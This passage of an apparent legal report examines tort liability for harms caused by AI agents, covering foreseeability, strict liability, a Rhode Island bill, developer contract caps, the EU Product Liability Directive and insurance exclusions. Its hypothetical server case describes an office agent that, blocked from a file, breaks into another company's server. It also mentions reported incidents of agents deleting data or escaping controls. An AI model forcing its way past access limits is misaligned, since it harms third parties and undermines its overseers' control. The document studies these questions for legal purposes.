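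Members disagreed about how serious the problems of proof are. Some thought courts could handle them like other complex evidence, partly by dividing responsibility among those at fault. Others thought the problems were far worse with AI agents than with earlier technology, because a claimant might have to examine the model's training data as well as its code. Even if the claimant had all of that data, there may be no agreed measure of how much data would have been enough.

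### When liability depends on knowledge

Where a legal rule depends on what the defendant knew, an agent's unpredictability could protect its deployer more completely. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced a simpler version of the problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Because of a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading firm's program sold Ether for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades and argued that the firm must have known they were a mistake. The majority considered what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. He had not known of any mistake, so the trades stood. A dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader who saw the trades would have recognised a mistake.

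That program followed fixed rules, so its programmer's state of mind was at least connected with what it did. An AI agent may do something that neither its developer nor its deployer considered. IMDA's group noted that the majority's approach might let whoever controls the agent disclaim liability just because it behaved unexpectedly. The dissenting judge's approach would avoid this but could leave traders less certain that their contracts would hold.

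### Abungu's proposal

Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, argues that American courts should relax the test of foreseeability when an autonomous agent injures someone and the victim sues the developer. He thinks an agent's unpredictability results from its developers' choices and shouldn't be treated as a fact of nature. Developers choose complex models over simpler ones that people can understand because the complex models perform better, and they set the agent a goal without specifying each step. He argues that it would be unfair to let them escape liability because of unpredictability they engineered.

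Abungu's reform concerns only the duty of care. American states differ widely on how foreseeability affects that duty. Some courts, such as Oregon's, in effect presume that a duty exists, and he would not change their approach. Others, including those in Iowa and Nebraska, presume a duty unless there is a strong policy reason against it. He would limit those reasons to extraordinary ones, such as national security. In states like New York, judges examine the particular facts before they recognise a duty, and may dismiss a claim before a jury hears it. He would have those courts find a personal injury foreseeable whenever it results from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent.

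Abungu illustrates the change with an agent that schedules a hospital's operations and wrongly gives low priority to a heart patient, who dies as a result. At present the developer might persuade a New York judge that nobody could have anticipated this particular error. Under his proposal the case would go ahead, but a jury could still find that the developer had been careful, or that the death was too remote from anything it did wrong. He would not change those later stages, because juries already assess them flexibly. Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, would ask courts to interpret foreseeability broadly at the later stage of proximate cause, the American term for the limit on liability for remote consequences.

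Abungu rejects the objection that unpredictability is inherent in advanced AI and that nobody chose it. He replies that complexity itself results from design decisions, and that the developers could have put more weight on transparency. His reply is only partly convincing, because the alternatives he mentions include decision trees and rule-based systems, which cannot do most of what a modern agent does. For many tasks, the developer's real choice is therefore whether to build the agent at all.

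The tort scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating have objected more generally to duties that do not depend on foreseeability. They argue that a person cannot take precautions against something nobody could foresee, so such a duty would not make anyone safer. Abungu answers that his proposal keeps foreseeability at the later stages, and that an easier test of duty might also encourage general precautions, such as more transparent models. He thinks any worry that more claims would discourage useful innovation is overstated, because the reform covers only personal injuries and careful developers could still win.

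The proposal would not directly affect deployers, but its reasoning may fit them better than it fits developers. A hospital that lets an agent discharge patients without review has chosen that autonomy when keeping a radiologist in the process was a practical alternative. An organisation that saves money by removing supervision has a weak argument that it could not have foreseen the result.

### The three cases

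Suppose the firm in the server case was careless because it left the product's enforced approval step switched off. It cannot defend itself by arguing that the agent decided to break in. AB 316 bars that argument in California, and in England the comparison with a child leads to the same result.

Whether the break-in was foreseeable depends on when it happened, since courts look at what the defendant should have known when it was careless. In 2024 the firm could have made a fairly convincing argument that nobody expected an office assistant to attack a server. That argument was no longer convincing by the autumn of 2026, after so much publicity about agents that deleted data or got into systems without permission. If the firm should have foreseen that an agent blocked from a file might force its way into somebody else's system, disruption to that system is a foreseeable type of harm, even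 if the particular method was not foreseeable.

A court that follows *Doughty* might still say that breaking into a server is a different kind of accident from overloading it or deleting a file by mistake. That distinction seems wrong after the events of 2026, because the risk that an agent will force its way past an obstacle is one of the main reasons to limit its access.

Even so, the provider would probably lose in England because its loss is mainly financial. It may also lose in California, where the state's highest court refused in 2019 to let businesses near a huge gas leak recover lost income when the leak had not injured anyone there or damaged their property. AB 316 does not alter that rule. In both places, the firm has a better defence in the type of loss than in the agent's unpredictability.

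If the provider had a claim, the firm might argue that the court should reduce the damages because the provider should have protected itself better. The provider had industry-standard security, which should be enough for now. IMDA's group wondered whether companies whose systems are used by agents will eventually have to guard against agents specifically, for instance with tests designed to keep software out.

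The strangers face one more difficulty, because identity thieves used their documents. The thieves are adults who chose freely, so the comparison with a child does not apply to them. But a deliberate crime does not always break the chain of causation. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), officers let young offenders escape from an island camp, and the offenders damaged a yacht nearby. The House of Lords held that the officers could owe the yacht's owners a duty, because such damage was very likely if the officers were careless. Identity theft is a similarly likely result of exposing personal documents. The strangers' negligence claim would still probably fail because their loss is also financial.

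In the hospital case, a missed tumour is the harm a hospital should expect when nobody checks its scans. The hospital could not have predicted which scan the agent would misread, but it could not have predicted which scan a radiologist would misread either.

The residents in the chlorine case can answer the defence just as easily. A gas leak is the obvious danger of opening the wrong valve. The agent's reason for opening it, however strange, concerns only how the harm came about.

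### Why AB 316 does not create strict liability

Under AB 316, the residents must prove that the company was careless, that its agent released the gas, and that the gas injured them. Under strict liability, they would not have to prove carelessness. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill would not make claimants' cases any easier to prove.

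The chemical company in the earlier example chose and supervised its agent well. If its plant were in California, it could not tell the jury that the agent was to blame for opening the valve by its own decision. But the company could defeat the residents' negligence claim without that argument, by showing that it had taken every reasonable precaution.

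## Strict liability for unusually dangerous activities

Common law courts impose strict liability on a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Under this rule, the chemical company might have to pay the residents even if it took every reasonable precaution. Several American scholars think strict liability should also cover advanced AI.

Strict liability falls on whoever carries on an unusually dangerous activity, even if everyone involved was careful, so the injured person does not have to show that a human behind the software was careless. It is easy to confuse with an exception to the ordinary contractor rule, because judges have used words like "ultra-hazardous" for both. The exception makes someone who hires a contractor for dangerous work liable if the contractor does it carelessly.

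### Hiring a contractor for dangerous work

The leading English case on the exception is *Honeywill and Stein v Larkin Brothers* (1934). Honeywill had done acoustic work in a cinema and hired photographers to take pictures of it. Indoor photography then required a flash of burning magnesium powder, and the photographers lit theirs too close to a curtain, which caught fire. Honeywill paid the cinema's owners and sued the photographers to get the money back. The photographers argued that Honeywill had not been liable to the owners, so it need not have paid. The Court of Appeal held that Honeywill had been liable, because the work was dangerous by nature and Honeywill could not delegate the duty to take precautions.

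The same court narrowed the exception drastically in *Biffa Waste Services Ltd v Maschinenfabrik Ernst Hese GmbH* (2008), where Lord Justice Stanley Burnton gave the judgment. A Swedish company had supplied a machine for a recycling plant under construction in Leicester. The machine needed modifying, and the company, which had no staff in the country, hired a firm of welders. A spark from the welding ignited combustible material inside the machine, and the fire badly damaged the plant. The trial judge held the Swedish company liable for the welders' carelessness, partly because he considered welding near combustible material to be extra-hazardous.

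Estates Gazette reports that the Court of Appeal thought it irrational to count the combustible material as part of the hazard while ignoring the known precautions against it, so the activity to assess was simply welding. The exception now covers only work that is exceptionally dangerous whatever precautions people take, and very little work meets that description. Magnesium photography might not qualify, since the photographers could have moved away from the curtain.

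American law is more favourable to the injured person. Under section 416 of the second Restatement, if work is likely to create a "peculiar risk" of physical harm unless someone takes special precautions, the hirer is liable when the contractor carelessly fails to take them. Section 427 applies the same rule to work with a special danger inherent in or normal to it. An American claimant can therefore argue that the work falls within the exception because it needs precautions, whereas in England the defendant can argue that it falls outside because precautions would be effective.

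### *Rylands v Fletcher* and its limits

The mill owners held liable in *Rylands* did not know about the old coal workings under their land, and the arbitrator did not find them negligent. Justice Blackburn said that anyone who brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". Lord Cranworth agreed that such a person is responsible "however careful he may have been" (speech reprinted in Legal Guide's *Dangerous Escapes*).

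Lord Cairns restricted the rule to a "non-natural" use of land, which later judges took to mean an extraordinary use. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), the House of Lords held that the type of damage must also be foreseeable, and in *Transco v Stockport* (2003) it confirmed that the rule does not cover personal injury.

In *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994), the High Court of Australia absorbed the rule in *Rylands* into negligence by five votes to two. But it also held that an occupier who allows a dangerous substance or activity onto its premises owes a non-delegable duty to people outside who depend on it to keep them safe. The authority was extending its cold store in Tasmania, where General Jones kept frozen vegetables. A contractor's welders carelessly set fire to stacked cartons of insulation that burned fiercely once alight, and the fire destroyed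 the vegetables. Because the authority's duty was non-delegable, it had to pay for the contractor's carelessness.

The fires in Leicester and Tasmania were similar, but the English court treated the activity as welding in general, while the Australian court treated it as welding close to that particular insulation. The Australian court did not think it mattered that reasonable precautions would have prevented the fire.

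### The American tests

Section 519 of the second Restatement makes anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity liable for harm to people, land or movable property, even if they exercised "the utmost care". It covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. Section 520 lists six factors for courts to consider:

- whether there is a high degree of risk
- whether any harm is likely to be great
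- whether reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk
- how far the activity is from being a matter of common usage
- whether it is inappropriate to the place
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

Section 20 of the third Restatement replaces these with two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

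*Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990) shows how hard the requirement about care is to satisfy. In 1979 a railway tank car leaked acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, in a yard near Chicago. The authorities evacuated nearby homes, and the railway that ran the yard had to spend about $981,000 on decontamination. The railway sued American Cyanamid, the manufacturer that had shipped the chemical.

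A federal appeals court rejected the strict liability claim. Judge Posner wrote that the chemical, acrylonitrile, had not corroded the rail car. Careless maintenance or inspection seemed to have caused the leak, and negligence law already gave people a reason to take care. Strict liability was for accidents that care could not prevent, and that could be avoided only by moving the activity, changing it or doing less of it. He added that abnormal danger is "a property not of substances, but of activities", so the court had to consider how dangerous it was to ship acrylonitrile by rail through a city.

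Many other courts have reasoned this way. Boston's 1999 article *Strict Liability for Abnormally Dangerous Activity* reviewed roughly 100 decisions and found that claimants rarely won. Courts were supposed to weigh the six factors together, but they treated the one about reasonable care as decisive. They also made that factor harder to satisfy by asking whether care could reduce the risk to an acceptable level instead of whether it could eliminate the risk.

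Boston found that courts usually define the activity broadly too. When an underground petroleum tank leaks, for example, most courts would treat the activity as storing petroleum underground, which is reasonably safe in sound tanks. A court that defined the activity as storing petroleum in leaking tanks would find that no amount of care could remove the danger, because the definition already includes the leak.

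### The argument for including AI

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares developing the most advanced AI systems to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. He argues that courts ask questions that are too narrow in negligence cases. When a driver runs someone over, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or needed such a large vehicle. Similarly, a court is unlikely to ask whether a company should have released a system it did not fully understand. Since nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe, Weil thinks a company can follow every accepted practice and still impose serious risks on other people.

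Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, makes a similar argument from OpenAI's escape incidents. Porcaro argues that advanced models create a risk to computer systems that safeguards cannot fully remove, and that strict liability would also spare judges and juries from working out what reasonable care means in a field that changes so quickly. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of physical harm, not of stolen data or financial loss, but thinks that courts or state legislatures could extend the doctrine to cover such harms.

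Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, applies the six factors to a widely used AI tool that predicts which patients need extra care. The tool favoured White patients over Black ones, and Henson argues that its use could count as abnormally dangerous. She would drop the factors on common usage and location for AI, because a tool's danger depends on neither.

Her example is weak under existing law. Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that a tool of this kind was biased because it used past spending on patients to measure how ill they were. A different measure removed most of the bias. The harm was serious, but choosing the measure more carefully would have prevented much of it, and courts usually give that reason for rejecting strict liability.

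### Whether using an AI agent fits the test

Weil and Porcaro are probably right that no developer can yet guarantee how a model will behave. But section 20 concerns the risk that remains when everyone takes reasonable care, so a court would consider the deployer's precautions as well as the developer's. An office agent with sensible limits on its access might still misbehave, but it would seldom injure anyone. The argument for strict liability is stronger where an agent would be useless without wide access, because the deployer then cannot remove the risk without losing the benefit.

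The common usage requirement is becoming harder to meet. Under the third Restatement, an activity in common usage is not abnormally dangerous, however risky it is. Ramakrishnan expects models with dangerous capabilities to spread as more companies learn to build them, so the requirement could eventually rule out strict liability for them. An activity can also be in common usage even if few people carry it on. The Restatement's commentary gives the example of electricity, which a few companies supply to nearly everyone.

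A dangerous activity becomes exempt from strict liability when it becomes common, which may seem perverse. The usual justification is that people who all impose similar risks on each other and share the benefits, as drivers do, have less reason to complain. This works fairly well for AI office assistants but not for an agent that runs a chemical plant, because the neighbours impose no such risk on the plant.

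Strict liability therefore depends largely on whether the activity is defined as using AI agents in general or as the particular task the agent performs. Using agents in general cannot be abnormally dangerous, since most of them write code, answer customers or book meetings. A claimant will want a narrower definition, such as letting an unsupervised agent control industrial valves.

The reasoning in *Biffa* is a strong objection to that description. Supervision is a precaution, so a claimant who makes its absence part of the activity is assessing the hazard without something that would have reduced it. If supervision would have made the agent reasonably safe, the claim that the deployer should have supervised it is a claim in negligence. The description would be fair only if supervision could not make the task safe, perhaps because the agent has to act faster than any person could follow.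 In most cases, then, strict liability will depend on the task rather than on whether a person or an agent performs it.

### Ramakrishnan's objections

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability makes a company pay for all the harm it causes even though the company cannot charge for all the good it does. General-purpose AI probably benefits many people who never pay the developer. If developers are liable whenever someone misuses information about safe doses of a common medicine, they will train their models to refuse such questions far too often. Under negligence, they would be liable only if giving the information was unjustified.

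Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would meet this objection by subsidising AI development that benefits outsiders. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not affect the choice whether to answer questions about medicines, because answering would still expose the developer to liability and refusing would not. He also seems right that a subsidy precise enough to reward useful answers would be very hard to run.

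The objection also applies to deployers, as the earlier example of the 1,000 patients with tumours shows. The hospital's agent missed 60 tumours, while its radiologists would have missed 130, including 50 through carelessness. Suppose the hospital is strictly liable for the agent's misses but liable for its radiologists' misses only when they are careless. It would pay for 60 missed tumours with the agent and 50 with the radiologists, so it could reduce its damages by going back to the radiologists, who would miss 70 more tumours. Making the hospital strictly liable for both would remove this incentive, but few people would want hospitals to pay for every tumour that a careful doctor misses.

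His objections about misuse are weaker against deployers, because a deployer that sends its own agent to do a job is itself the user. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to hack into a cryptocurrency wallet and steal the contents. Strict liability for misuse would make the developer pay for the theft, which he thinks no court would accept.

Courts draw the same distinction in cases about dangerous goods. Ramakrishnan notes that they have generally refused to extend strict liability from people who use such goods to people who sell or distribute them. A blasting company is strictly liable for a blast, but the shop that sold it the dynamite is not. This is a serious obstacle to Weil's proposal as it applies to developers, but it doesn't prevent a claim against a deployer whose agent does something abnormally dangerous.

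Strict liability could instead cover only a model's most dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line. A model that attacks power stations by itself is more dangerous than one that finds flaws in sophisticated code, which is more dangerous than one that finds flaws in simple code. But these are differences of degree, and he thinks that to draw a line between them, a court would have to make the same judgments about risk and justification as in negligence cases. A legislature could draw a clearer line for deployers by listing the tasks covered, as safety regulators already do with hazardous chemicals.

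### The disagreement in Singapore

IMDA's working group disagreed about whether *Rylands* offers a useful comparison. Some members thought an agent behaving unexpectedly was rather like a dangerous thing escaping from land, but others were wary of calling agents dangerous at all. The paper notes that the rule has been applied to "hot works", which include welding. The kind of work that was too ordinary for the English exception in *Biffa* may therefore still attract strict liability in Singapore.

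The group also disagreed about creating a new form of strict liability for agents. Supporters thought it would compensate victims without making them trace a fault through training, system design and deployment. Opponents feared that firms would stay out of some markets if they faced open-ended liability for harm that can spread unpredictably. They also thought it unfair to treat a company that had invested in testing and safeguards like one that had not. Others replied that even a careful company knew agents were unpredictable when it chose to use them.

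One option the group considered would make the developer, the deployer and the company that built the agent share liability from the start. The victim could claim against any of them, and they would divide the cost according to how much control each had. Alternatively, one company could pay first and recover from the rest. The group recognised that either arrangement might lead to long disputes over technical evidence, but the victim would no longer have to wait for them to end.

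As a compromise, the law might impose strict liability only for specific high-risk uses or for dealings between businesses and consumers. It might also cap damages or protect only people within one or two "hops" of the agent. The paper does not define a hop. In the server case, a one-hop limit would presumably protect the cloud provider, whose system the agent entered, but not the strangers whose documents were stored there.

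### Rhode Island's bill

A Rhode Island bill would make developers strictly liable without requiring proof of abnormal danger. Senator Victoria Gu said that an earlier version, introduced in 2025, "narrowly focuses on accidental harms", where an AI system does something harmful that its user never intended (What's Up Newp, 2025).

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) makes a developer liable for injuries caused by its AI's conduct, however careful the developer was, if that conduct would have been negligence, an intentional tort or a crime had "an adult human of sound mind" done it. The developer is not liable if the user or a company that modified the system intended the conduct or carelessly brought it about. Where a tort requires a particular state of mind, the court presumes that the AI had it if a person acting in the same way would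 have had it. The developer can try to rebut this presumption, but not by arguing that software has no mind.

This is close to making the developer vicariously liable for its software. In principle the bill does not cover deployers, but it defines "developer" to include anyone who fine-tunes an existing model by training it on more data. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on its own scans could therefore be a developer.

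The bill would also protect developers in ways its sponsors may not have intended. A developer has an "absolute defense" if it proves that the system met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. The defence covers liability under the common law as well as under the bill, so the careless developer in Ramakrishnan's mushroom example could defeat even a negligence claim, because the model itself behaved reasonably. In the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), the equivalent defence for an AI that merely performs poorly applied only to strict liability.

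Business groups opposed the bill for other reasons. Gilrein (2026), writing for TechNet, objected that there is no established human standard of care for everything a general-purpose model might do. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) argued that a model's original developer knows little about how others use it and has little control over them. That is a reasonable argument in developers' favour, but it suggests that deployers should bear more of the liability.

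According to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026), on March 26, 2026 a committee recommended holding the bill for further study. It appears to have gone no further, and the 2025 versions did not pass.

The European Parliament had gone further in October 2020, when it asked the European Commission to propose strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. An operator would not have been able to escape liability by proving that it had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. Parliament's proposal would have capped damages at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property and some financial losses. The Commission instead proposed the mainly fault-based directive that it later dropped.

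| Proposal | Developers | Deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Weil | Liable for training and releasing advanced AI | Perhaps, since one of his examples is a drug company using AI to run a trial |
| Henson | Liable, with compulsory insurance | Possibly, if their use of a tool meets her test |
| Porcaro | Liable if they host or use the model | Liable as users, jointly with the host |
| Shared liability, in IMDA's paper | Liable | Liable |
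| Rhode Island General Assembly's bill | Liable | Not liable, unless they fine-tune a model |
| European Parliament, 2020 | Liable if they keep some control over the system | Liable for high-risk systems |

### The three cases

The patient in the hospital case has no claim under the existing rules on dangerous activities. Reading scans is an ordinary part of medicine, and although a missed tumour can kill, the danger comes from the disease and from reading the scan badly. She does not need strict liability if the hospital has broken its non-delegable duty. Rhode Island's bill might give her a claim against the developer if a careful radiologist would have seen the tumour. The hospital's failure to have anyone check the scan would not necessarily protect the developer, because the test under the bill is whether the user's carelessness led to the AI's conduct, and the agent would have misread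 the scan anyway.

The firm in the server case is not strictly liable either. Its agent did an everyday office task, sensible limits on access would have removed most of the risk, and nobody suffered physical harm. Even a court that accepted Porcaro's argument about advanced AI would have to extend the doctrine to financial loss to hold the firm strictly liable. Under Rhode Island's bill, the developer might have to pay for the break-in, which would be unlawful if a person did it. But if the firm had carelessly left an enforced approval step switched off, the developer could try to escape strict liability by arguing that this carelessness led to the break-in.

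The chlorine case is easier because the residents can rely on the danger of the gas and do not have to prove anything about AI. In a US state that treats storing large amounts of chlorine near a town as abnormally dangerous, the company is liable whether the gas escapes because of an agent, a sleepy operator or a corroded pipe. The company cannot defend itself by showing that it tested the agent for a year and installed a shut-off. The residents also avoid the question of whether software can be careless, which they would face under section 416 or 427.

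It is less certain whether a particular state would treat chlorine this way, but the plant's use of AI would not change the answer. In *Luthringer v. Moore* (1948), the Supreme Court of California held a pest controller strictly liable when poisonous gas seeped out of a basement he was fumigating and injured someone upstairs. In *Erbrich Products v. Wills* (1987), an Indiana appeals court refused to impose strict liability for a chlorine leak from a bleach factory because it thought reasonable care could prevent such leaks. The residents would have to persuade the court that storing so much chlorine beside a town is highly dangerous even if the plant is well run.

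In England, storing the chlorine should itself satisfy the rule in *Rylands*. Lord Goff said in *Cambridge Water* that storing substantial quantities of chemicals on industrial premises was "an almost classic case of non-natural use". But under that rule the residents could recover only for damage to their property, such as ruined gardens or corroded metal. They would have to prove negligence to recover for their injuries, so the carefully run company would probably not have to pay for those.

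## Moving the cost to suppliers, customers, insurers and employees

A deployer that has to pay an injured person will usually try to recover the money from someone else, starting with the developer. The two companies can divide the risk by contract, but a deployer that signs up online has to accept the developer's standard terms.

### What the developers' terms offer

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit each side's liability to the "Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 months". The limit applies even if Anthropic was negligent, and the terms exclude lost profits and other indirect losses. A firm that spends £500 a month on its office agent could recover at most £6,000 from Anthropic, whatever the agent did. The terms also leave the customer to decide where a person should review the output.

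Anthropic indemnifies its customers without a cap, but only against claims that the service or its output infringes intellectual property. The indemnity would not cover a claim by a patient whose tumour the agent missed. OpenAI's indemnity for output is also limited to intellectual property claims. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, users of its agents are "responsible for actions they take" and must provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences".

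Sometimes the customer has to indemnify the developer. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement required business customers to cover third-party claims related to the customer's own applications or to use that broke the agreement. The agreement capped most liability at 12 months' payments, but not indemnities, so a customer could owe OpenAI far more than OpenAI would normally owe the customer. Suppose a hospital on such terms built its agent on ChatGPT for Healthcare, which OpenAI tells customers not to use for analysing medical images. If the patient sued OpenAI, the hospital might have to pay OpenAI's damages and legal costs.

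A large hospital group can negotiate, and a specialist developer might agree to cover misdiagnosis. Smaller deployers may hope that a court will strike out an unreasonable cap on the developer's liability. In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets a business limit its liability for negligence only if the term is reasonable, and forbids any limit for death or personal injury. But Anthropic's terms for UK customers choose Irish law and arbitration in Dublin, so an English firm may not be able to use the Act.

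Even where the Act applies, it may not help a deployer that has paid an injured person. In *Thompson v T Lohan (Plant Hire)* (1987), a company had hired out an excavator with its driver, on terms that made the customer responsible for the driver's negligence. The driver carelessly killed a man, whose widow recovered damages from the plant company. The company then used the clause to recover the money from its customer. The Court of Appeal allowed this because the Act protects victims, and the widow still had her damages. The Act did not stop two businesses from agreeing which of them would bear the cost. OpenAI's clause on agents has much the same purpose, except that the customer is hiring software instead of a driver.

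### Contribution from a careless developer

Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, a deployer without an indemnity can claim contribution from anyone else who is liable for the same damage. The court sets a share that is "just and equitable" given how far each party was responsible, and it can order one party to pay everything. A hospital that was liable only because its duty was non-delegable could seek the whole sum from a careless developer.

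However, an English deployer can claim a contribution from the developer only if the developer was also liable to the injured person. Whittaker notes that the developer of a general-purpose model probably will not be liable if the use was unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. The deployer will usually get no contribution if the developer was careful or owed the injured person no duty.

The supply contract can also restrict contribution, because the 1978 Act does not override express terms that regulate or exclude it. Anthropic's cap covers damages "arising out of or related to" its terms, in tort as well as contract. A deployer could argue that contribution is distinct from damages, but a clause this broad would probably cover it.

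### A claim for £1 million

Suppose a court orders the hospital to pay a patient £1 million. The developer's liability to the hospital is capped at £100,000, and a court would put 40% of the responsibility on the developer. Ignoring legal costs, the hospital's position depends on the contract and on whether the developer was at fault:

| Position | Hospital recovers | Hospital is left with |
|---|---|---|
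| Developer 40% responsible, no cap | £400,000 | £600,000 |
| Developer 40% responsible, cap applies to contribution | £100,000 | £900,000 |
| Developer not liable to the patient and not in breach of contract | £0 | £1,000,000 |
| Developer gave a full indemnity with no cap | £1,000,000 | £0 |

The cap costs the hospital £300,000, and the developer pays only a quarter of the share the court thought fair.

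The patient never agreed to the cap, and the developer and the hospital are each liable to her for the full amount, so she could sue the developer alone and collect £1 million. The developer could then claim £600,000 from the hospital as contribution. The hospital would be £300,000 better off than if she had sued it first, unless it had agreed to indemnify the developer. Most patients will sue the hospital, though, because its duty to them is much easier to prove.

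### The EU's Product Liability Directive

EU law is about to make claims against developers easier. The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Solicitors Journal notes that it treats software and AI systems as products even when they are not part of a physical device. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the producer was careless. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) contrasts this with the UK's strict product liability, which probably does not cover standalone software.

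Only human beings can claim under the Directive, although an insurer or someone else who has legally taken over a person's claim can bring it. The Directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data that is not used professionally.

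If the three test cases happened in the EU, the patient and the residents near the chlorine plant would have suffered damage that the Directive covers. The cloud provider could not claim because it is a company. The strangers probably could not either, because the agent exposed their documents without destroying them, and the Directive does not cover money lost to identity thieves.

A deployer cannot use the Directive to recover its own business losses, but it may benefit indirectly. Some injured people will sue the developer instead. If an injured person sues the deployer, national law may let the deployer claim contribution from a strictly liable developer, even one that was careful. The Directive forbids contract terms that limit what the injured person can recover. It does not generally stop companies from agreeing how to share the cost, so a contractual cap on the developer's liability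 to the deployer could still leave the deployer with most of the cost.

The Directive can also make the deployer liable as a manufacturer. The term covers a company that develops software for its own use, and one that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. A change is substantial if, for example, it gives the product a new purpose that the original risk assessment did not foresee and so creates a new hazard. Connecting an agent to the office calendar would not normally be enough, but retraining a general-purpose model to decide which patients can go home might be.

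The law is less clear if the hospital makes such a change to a product it bought and then uses the result only on its own premises. The Directive defines putting into service as the first use of a product that was not already on the market. The hospital would argue that the agent was on the market before the change, and the patient would argue that the retrained agent was a new product. If she is right, she can sue the hospital without proving carelessness, although the hospital is not liable for a defect in a part that its changes did not affect.

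### Customers and strangers

Deployers can try to pass the risk to their own customers through disclaimers. Under English law, neither a contract term nor a notice can exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence, so a hospital could not protect itself from that liability by having patients sign a form accepting the agent's mistakes. For other losses, a disclaimer must be fair if the customer is a consumer and must usually be reasonable if the customer is a business.

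American courts are more willing to enforce agreements not to sue for negligence, but they do not enforce all of them. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a hospital had required a patient to sign one before admitting him. The Supreme Court of California refused to enforce it because people who need medical care have little choice about signing.

Disclaimers are even less useful against strangers, who are not parties to the contract. In the server case, the terms that make the firm responsible for its agent may help the developer against the firm, but they do not reduce any claim the cloud provider has against either of them. Similarly, a sign warning that an AI agent works the valves would not affect the residents' claim against the chemical company, because residents do not agree to bear the risk by reading a warning.

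### Insurers

Deployers usually rely on liability insurance to pay for losses they cannot recover elsewhere. Until recently, ordinary business policies often covered losses involving AI because nothing in them excluded it, which insurance lawyers call "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains why this makes insurers uncomfortable. One badly calibrated vision system on a production line can approve a whole run of defective goods, which may lead to thousands of claims at once, and insurers have few past losses on which to base a price.

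In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes two narrower versions, one limited to personal and advertising injury and the other to liability for products and completed work.

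The exclusions define generative AI as a trained model that can create content or responses, which would describe most AI agents, including one that operates valves. They can apply even when AI is not the main cause of the loss. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a building contractor that uses AI for a single estimate and may have no cover if that estimate contributes to a later claim.

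Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance, found 4,078 state filing records for these exclusions by the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. The count shows that insurers want to be able to use the exclusions, but not how many policies contain them. Douglas reports in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that Lior doubts AI insurance will grow out of exclusions, as cyber insurance did, because AI is used for so many purposes. Lior would prefer insurers to adapt their existing policies. The filings suggest that many insurers are at least preparing to exclude AI from those policies instead.

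Some companies now sell policies that expressly cover AI. Armilla, which arranges insurance backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, offers up to $25 million of cover, and each policy includes independent certification of the AI system. Fortune (2025) described a start-up, AIUC, that combines insurance for agents with audits and certification. Another start-up, Harbor, wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad decisions before they take effect and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

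Insurers may also ask for the supervision that a deployer hoped to avoid paying for. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* quotes an industry source who has started to see insurers look for human involvement in AI-assisted client messages, and for companies to log and audit their AI's output.

A deployer's promise to indemnify its own customers could be uninsured. Armilla, which has a commercial interest in the point, notes that a technology company's policy may exclude liabilities the company took on by contract. An insurer that does pay normally takes over the deployer's claim against the developer, subject to any cap on it. In the £1 million example, the insurer would recover the same £100,000.

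### The human reviewer as scapegoat

In principle, an English employer can recover damages from the employee whose carelessness made it liable. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), a lorry driver reversed into his own father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurer compensated the father, then sued the son in the company's name and won. The decision was so unpopular that insurers agreed not to bring such claims unless the employee had colluded or committed deliberate misconduct. California generally requires employers to bear losses that employees incur in doing their jobs. Someone who carelessly approves an AI agent's mistake is therefore unlikely to pay the damages, but may well lose their job or professional licence.

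The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this risk in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for events they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples included the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

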